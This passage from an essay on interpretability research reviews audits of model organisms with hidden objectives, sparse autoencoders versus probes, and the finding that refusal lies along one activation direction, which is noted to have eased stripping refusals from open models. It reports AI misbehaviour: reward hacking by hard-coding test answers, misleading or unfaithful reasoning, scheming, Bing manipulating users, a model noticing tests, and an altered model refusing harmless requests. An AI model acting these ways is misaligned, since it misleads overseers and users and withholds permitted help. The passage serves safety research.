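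Chat alone succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 percent without looking inside the model. It used a second AI to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that used the model's internals helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On those models, the tools raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the average by three or four points, although that training penalised only confessions and did not target the tools. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

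Autoencoders helped in some cases. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 run of 16 with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, whose features pointed it to AI governance. But two tools that only varied the prompts reached 15 of 16. For another model, which cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, the autoencoder revealed a closely related feature, but the investigator didn't follow it up. A stronger investigator than Haiku might do better with the same information, so the low scores partly reflect Haiku's limits.

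These rates give some sense of how far audits are from Greenblatt's factor of ten. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 22.2 percent of runs on the hardest group of models. If an audit had that success rate and no false alarms, finding nothing would give a factor of only about 1.3. The plain-text tool had the highest success rate of any tool on any group, 86.6 percent on the easiest models, which corresponds to a factor of about 7.5.

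#### When models don't give themselves away

Behavioural methods may be ahead partly because of the models they were tested on. *Pando* (2026) describes a set of model organisms that explain their decisions faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were faithful, prompting alone matched or beat every method that used the model's internals. When they were missing or misleading, some internal methods had an advantage, notably gradient-based attribution, which calculates how sensitive an output is to each part of the input. A competent schemer's explanations would also be missing or misleading, so this result is some support for examining a model's internals. It is weaker support for the bottom-up approach, because attribution doesn't require an explanation of the mechanism.

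In October 2026, *How to train your model organism* reported a similar pattern in models with a planted gender or race bias in clinical questions. An AI auditor working from behaviour alone found the bias more often in models that stated it more often, with a correlation of 0.79.

Shlegeris's worry about easy organisms also has experimental support. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. Even so, the method greatly affected how easily tools could read the quirk from the activations. The quirk was often harder to read when the team mixed it into an ordinary stage of training, which is closer to how a flaw would arise naturally, than when they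 added it afterwards. It was generally much harder still to read in models that learned it by imitating another model's answers. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the team left them out of the main results.

A tool's score on model organisms therefore depends heavily on how researchers made them, and nobody knows which method produces behaviour most like natural scheming. All these behaviours are also much simpler than scheming. The experiments can show that a tool fails on an easy case, but a success is weak evidence of how likely the tool is to miss a real schemer, which is the probability Greenblatt and Dearnaley needed.

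### Would the list contain the model's own variables?

Enumerative safety also assumes that the listed features are the units in which the model computes. Nanda thought autoencoders provided evidence for this. If a dictionary has 16 times as many entries as the layer has dimensions, and half are interpretable, then the layer seems to hold eight times as many meaningful directions as dimensions. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, replied with a thought experiment that received more votes than any other comment on the dialogue.

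A hypothetical model draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and the next thirty layers draw whatever those numbers describe. An autoencoder trained on the later layers would probably find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". But the later layers don't use the concept of a giraffe. Someone who set the fifty numbers by hand could make these layers draw a unicorn, even if the training data contained no unicorns. The list of features would describe the animals in the data but omit the variables that determine what the model draws.

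Bushnaq thought this would happen often, because autoencoders are designed to find features that are rarely active, while variables that are useful for computation tend to be active often. Size and furriness, for example, apply to every animal and can occur in any combination, so a few such variables can describe many animals. This matters for safety because a harmful plan might be an unusual combination of ordinary variables, with no entry of its own on the list.

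The blogger nostalgebraist agreed that an autoencoder with a large dictionary would fail in this way on a single-task model, but thought language models were different because they perform a vast number of tasks and only about one at a time. Few texts involve an animal's height, the Latin subjunctive and Rust code at once, so the variables for each task are rarely active, even if the task uses all of them together. When dictionary space is limited, it may then be better to use 50 entries for the real variables for drawing animals than 1,000 for individual species.

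This is a good defence of autoencoders as research tools, but a weaker defence of enumerative safety. It assumes the dictionary is too small to have an entry for every species, whereas a complete list of features requires a very large dictionary.

Marks, who later led Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment, had already tried a partial test with Aaron Mueller and David Bau. They trained autoencoders on Pythia-70m, a small language model, and on a copy with random parameters. If the features came only from patterns in the text, both models should have produced good ones. In the random model, most features fired on more than 10 percent of tokens with no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones responded to a single token, such as "man". The real model's features looked much better. Adam Jermyn, of Anthropic, reported that his team had found a similar result, though Greenblatt noted that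 the team's automated scores clearly separated trained from random models only after a correction for single-token features.

The control shows that autoencoders detect something that comes from training. It doesn't answer Bushnaq's argument, because his drawing model is also trained, and randomising its parameters would remove the "giraffe" feature.

A more direct test is to intervene on the features. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a toy model with known features and trained autoencoders to recover them. Even in a good autoencoder, 2 of the 22 entries that matched a true feature's direction never fired when that feature was present. In a poor one, 17 of 22 never fired. Bal also tried 83 concepts on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, but only 7 had a matching entry, and 1 of those was inert. That sample is too small to show much about language models.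 The toy result is still a problem for a safety list, because an auditor could find the right entry, see that it didn't fire, and wrongly conclude that the feature was absent.

### Amodei and Nanda in 2025

Dario Amodei nevertheless made interpretability central to his plans for safe AI. In his 2025 essay, he called working out what models are thinking a task of overriding importance. He hoped researchers would eventually be able to give a model something like a brain scan, which would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, and he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Detecting most problems is a weaker goal than enumerative safety, which aims to rule out deception altogether. An audit that caught nine in ten scheming models, with no false alarms, could reasonably count as detecting "most" of them, and a clean result would lower the odds that a model was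 scheming by a factor of ten, which is the limit Greenblatt gave.

Nanda had moved closer to the sceptics by then. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, published that May, he no longer believed interpretability would lead to highly reliable safeguards against deception in very advanced systems. He did not expect behavioural methods to do so either. He still supported investing in interpretability, because several imperfect checks that fail in different ways can catch more than any one alone.

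## Explaining refusals, and the comparison with probes and other simpler methods

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Nanda hoped to test interpretability on things that chat models do in practice. He wanted his students to find out why models hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact), why a model refuses a particular request, and why jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals) succeed. He also wanted them to study whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, why Microsoft's Bing chatbot manipulated users and, more speculatively, whether models plan or have goals.

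The sceptics thought these questions were much harder than anything interpretability researchers had tackled. They would be shocked and very impressed by an answer to any of them, since by their definition no interpretability work had yet succeeded on a model trained for a real task. Nanda asked about a weaker result, an explanation that covered 20 to 60 percent of the behaviour and had some practical effect, such as suggesting a new jailbreak. The sceptics said they would welcome the practical effect, but would want a serious comparison with other methods and would count the effect as little evidence for the explanation.

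### The refusal project

The participants planned the refusal project in the most detail. Nanda proposed using Llama 2 7B Chat, a small chat model from Meta, and a set of requests that it might or might not refuse. Researchers would look for the components responsible for refusals by activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another to see whether the output changes. They would swap single words, such as "bomb" for "carrot", to see which components reacted, then train a sparse autoencoder on the most important ones and hope for interpretable features. Nanda left the later steps unspecified and expected to change course several times.

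Greenblatt proposed judging success by whether the researchers could make strong predictions about refusals that were not obvious beforehand. For instance, they might write prompts that looked entirely innocent but that the model would reliably refuse. This test avoids the dispute over what percentage of a component an explanation has to cover, because anyone can run the prompts and check the predictions. Nanda liked the idea.

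A week after the dialogue, Andy Arditi and colleagues, working in a different mentoring programme, published first results on the same model in *Refusal mechanisms*. They wrote 32 instructions of the form "Tell me how to make a ...", half ending in a harmful object and half in a harmless one, and compared the model's scores for starting its reply with "Sorry" and with "Sure". When they patched the output of six attention heads from a harmful request into a harmless one about making a pie, the model's reply included a warning that it couldn't give a recipe with illegal ingredients. When they doubled the signal, the model refused outright, though it still treated the request as one about a pie. The team inferred that the model represents a task separately from whether the task is harmful. But ablating the six heads on harmful requests did not stop the refusals, so the model must have had other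 ways of producing them.

Arditi continued the work that winter under Nanda's supervision. According to the team's forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, their original plan led them to the rough outline of a refusal circuit, but it gave them little insight, so they looked for a feature instead. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that in each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, refusal depends largely on one direction in the activations. Changing how strongly a model represents that direction can weaken its refusals of harmful requests or make it refuse harmless ones. One altered model refused to list five machine learning books on the grounds that doing so would be unethical.

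This is at best a partial success by Greenblatt's test. The finding supports strong predictions about what a model will do when researchers alter its activations, and those predictions held across many models. But the team produced the strange refusals by changing the model's internals, and did not find innocent-looking prompts that an unaltered model would refuse. Finding such prompts would require knowing how a model gets from the words of a request to the refusal direction, which the team said they did not fully understand. They also did not fully understand how the direction leads to the text of a refusal, and said it might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing a person could interpret.

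The team found the direction at the level of whole activations, after an attempt to build up from individual heads and neurons had stalled, so the work also falls outside the dialogue's definition of mechanistic interpretability. The sceptics had expected this sort of higher-level method to be more promising. But the result supports Nanda's view that a partial explanation can be worth having. He later called the paper probably one of the most influential he had supervised, and said it had inspired some research at every leading AI company. He also admitted that the team had been wrong to think publication added little risk. They had reasoned that people could already remove refusals from open models cheaply, but there was real demand for an easier way. So the work had a practical effect of the kind Nanda had imagined in the dialogue, though that effect didn't make models safer.

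### The other questions on the list

Anthropic took on most of the other questions in March 2025. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. They trained a set of more interpretable features to stand in for the model's neurons. For each prompt, they drew a graph showing which features had influenced which others on the way to the answer. They then checked parts of each graph by changing the corresponding features in the original model.

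They studied planning in rhyming couplets and found that features for candidate rhymes, such as "rabbit", were active before the model began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model end the line with a different word. They also studied hallucination, and found features that make the model decline to answer by default and others that switch these off when it recognises a name. If the model recognises the name but doesn't know the answer, it may make one up. To study written reasoning, they gave the model a hard calculation along with a suggested answer, and saw it work backwards from the suggestion while presenting its steps as an honest calculation.

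This is much closer to the bottom-up work the sceptics had in mind, and the rhyme experiment tested a prediction that could easily have failed. But the team said their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases were successes. The graphs also do not explain why the model's attention heads attend to some tokens rather than others. They show how the model can produce some behaviours on particular prompts, which falls well short of the general answers that would have shocked the sceptics.

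### Would something simpler do?

Greenblatt's support for the field depended on researchers eventually comparing it with other methods. The sceptics asked whether researchers could have learned the same facts just by playing with the model, or with simple experiments using probes or LEACE. LEACE, a method from 2023, removes from a model's activations everything that a linear classifier could use to detect a chosen property, while changing the activations as little as possible. If erasing a property changes the model's behaviour, researchers have some evidence that the model was using it, without first having to find a circuit.

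Habryka thought the best near-term use of interpretability might be to catch very obvious scheming that does not appear in a model's written reasoning. Researchers could ask the model an innocuous question related to escaping human control and check whether neurons associated with murder and deception became active. He acknowledged that this would miss most forms of deception, but thought it would serve as a warning sign.

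The sceptics replied that asking the model questions was easier and reasonably likely to work. To look inside the model, researchers could train a probe to recognise murder and deception and see whether it activated at suspicious moments. This would not require the concepts to correspond to any neuron or autoencoder feature. The sceptics still thought someone should try Habryka's experiment. They agreed that tracing the connections between features could improve on a probe, though it would be a much more demanding project. Nanda accepted that a probe was the obvious first step. He would trust an autoencoder feature somewhat more, but he expected deception to split into many subtler features that blended into the model's general understanding of people.

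#### "X is true" and "humans believe X"

Sam Marks, who had also commented on the dialogue's account of the field, described a case where a probe might not be enough. Suppose a model has one feature for "X is true" and another for "humans believe X", and researchers want to read the first from its activations. They can label only statements whose truth people already know, so the two features agree on all the training data. A probe trained on that data might track either one, and the difference would matter exactly when the model represented a truth that people did not know.

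Marks thought a rough mechanistic understanding could help. Researchers could collect every feature that classified the training statements correctly, and accept a new statement as true only if all of those features classified it as true. Or they could examine how the model computes each feature, and discard any that depended on features for social reasoning. He cited earlier work on classifying birds in pictures where the background was a misleading clue to the species. The researchers had roughly identified which attention heads dealt with properties such as colour and location. They ablated the heads likely to respond to the background, which improved the classifier without better labels.

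Greenblatt thought the idea was reasonable and could substantially reduce the risk from AI, though not in a very ambitious way. He mainly doubted whether any method would split a model into parts that people could label precisely enough. He could imagine researchers finding 30,000 features that all looked somewhat like truth, with no clear boundary between the real ones and the rest. The connections might be too diffuse to interpret, or every candidate might seem to rely on social reasoning. The model might have no feature for truth at all if truth was not important to it in the situations that mattered. He suspected that the bird task was easy enough for a model to do even after losing many of its parts, and that LEACE might have worked just as well.

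He also asked why this would improve on a probe. If several features fit the training data equally well, choosing among them helps only if the choice uses information that isn't in the data. The features' connections might provide that information, but researchers could examine a probe's connections too. He proposed training several truth probes that were forced to differ, tracing which features fed into each, and selecting the one that depended least on social reasoning. Marks had not considered this and said it would be very exciting if it worked. By the end, the two largely agreed that mechanistic evidence might help to choose between classifiers, but they still disagreed about whether autoencoder features would be better starting points than probes.

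### Autoencoders against probes

Researchers tested part of that remaining disagreement in 2025. An ordinary linear probe uses a weighted sum of all a model's activations $x$. A sparse probe uses only a few autoencoder features, so the two scores are

$$s_{\text{dense}} = w \cdot x + c \qquad\qquad s_{\text{sparse}} = \sum_{i \in S} v_i\, f_i(x) + c'$$

where $S$ is a small set of features and training sets the weights $w$ and $v_i$ and the constants $c$ and $c'$. The dense probe can use more information and should fit familiar data better. The hope for the sparse one was that a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns, and would therefore work better on unfamiliar data.

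Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, tested this on prompts with harmful intent. They used Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, with 4,046 training examples and a second set of 3,850 examples from different sources. The second set included jailbreaks that the probes had not seen and harmless requests about harmful text, such as a request for synonyms of its key words. The dense probe was nearly perfect on both sets. A single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. About 20 features could, and they also did well on new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the second set. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Dense probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

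Autoencoders did help the team notice that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with brackets. Correcting this may have helped the dense probes by removing a false clue. But Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found that simpler methods could also reveal such flaws. They tested autoencoder probes where they expected an advantage, including with scarce data and wrong labels. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they reported that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline, meaning a good simple method to compare against.

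Marks thought sparse probing was the wrong test. Even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that worked better on unfamiliar data, because using only a few human concepts doesn't necessarily make a classifier generalise better. He thought a fairer experiment would have people decide which features a classifier ought to use. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the features that looked related to gender, without needing data that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too. Marks said this made him less confident that the method would work on harder problems, but did not refute the argument for it. Someone questioned in reply whether the problem would arise in practice if researchers put as much effort into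 collecting data as into interpretability.

Probes can also fail on unfamiliar data. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied whether Gemma 2 represents that a question is answerable from the information given. On the kind of question used for training, the best autoencoder features reached an accuracy of about 0.8 and linear probes about 0.9. On other kinds, both were erratic. The probe did badly on questions about celebrities, where a few features did considerably better, and some features matched it on another set of reading questions. Combining features did not help on unfamiliar questions. For some kinds of question, the team found good features that their usual search had missed, but they did so using the data they were trying to generalise to. An auditor who has to choose a feature before seeing the new situation could not do this.

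Results from 2026 are mixed for sparsity but not encouraging for autoencoders. In one test, researchers altered a Llama model's activations to try to make it answer in a chosen language. A direction taken straight from the activations scored 84.5, and one built from autoencoder features scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues report this result in their survey but caution that the two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap. They also note that some favourable results for autoencoder classifiers came from comparisons with probes that read only the last token. In another study, probes that used the whole text reduced the apparent advantage.

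*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) is evidence that sparse probes can outperform dense ones. The probes used a model's activations to predict whether the model needed an external tool to answer a prompt. A sparse probe with 151 inputs based on individual neurons scored 0.934, and a dense probe with 94,720 inputs scored 0.880, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The dense probe had scored almost perfectly on its 900 training prompts, so it had probably learned accidental patterns, as the DeepMind team had originally expected of dense probes. But the sparse probe used neurons rather than autoencoder features and still needed labelled examples, so the result supports sparsity without showing that reverse-engineering the model is necessary.

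### The turn to practical tasks

Smith and colleagues stopped prioritising basic autoencoder research because of their probing results and failures elsewhere, though they did not think the probing results alone would have justified the change. They also suggested that the field had overinvested in this research. They kept autoencoders as a tool, mainly for investigating puzzling behaviour.

In his December 2025 talk, Nanda said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024, when his team was improving autoencoders on measures such as reconstruction. The team learned more once it asked what autoencoders could do. They were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, autoencoders worked less well than probes or simply adding or subtracting a direction.

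Nanda's favourite example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to behave perfectly in tests of misalignment, but it had often realised it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on prompts about being in a test and prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference. The model then seemed less aware of the test, so they could measure its behaviour again. Nanda thought this work mattered for safety, and said the field's earlier aim of near-complete understanding had contributed essentially nothing to it.

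Nanda's team now starts from something that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping models from noticing tests, and chooses a task on today's models that can stand in for it. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they have to look for an objective task that would show whether they have found anything true and useful. If they can't find one, they try another approach or move on. Nanda also considers carefully studying a model's behaviour to be suitable work for his team, even without looking at the model's internals.

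This is most of what the sceptics had asked for in 2023: practical tasks, measurable progress and comparison with simpler methods, whether or not those methods are mechanistic. Nanda allows more open-ended exploration, but only for a limited time. He has also largely given up the view that separated him from the sceptics, which was that existing progress on reverse-engineering was a good reason to continue it.

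Others still see a case for complete understanding. Barez and colleagues treat "pragmatic" and "ambitious" interpretability as separate research programmes with different aims, and warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. A stand-in task can show that a method works on today's models, but the method might fail on a more capable model in a way the task didn't test. In the discussion of the DeepMind results, one commenter similarly said that methods that don't look inside a model can be used to answer many questions today about why it did something, but may not always be enough.

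Marks's example of truth and human belief is also hard to turn into a practical task. Researchers need to know the right answers to score a method, but the method is most useful when they don't know them. They can build artificial versions of the task and use the answers only for scoring, as Marks did with the biographies. So far, simple methods have done well on those too.
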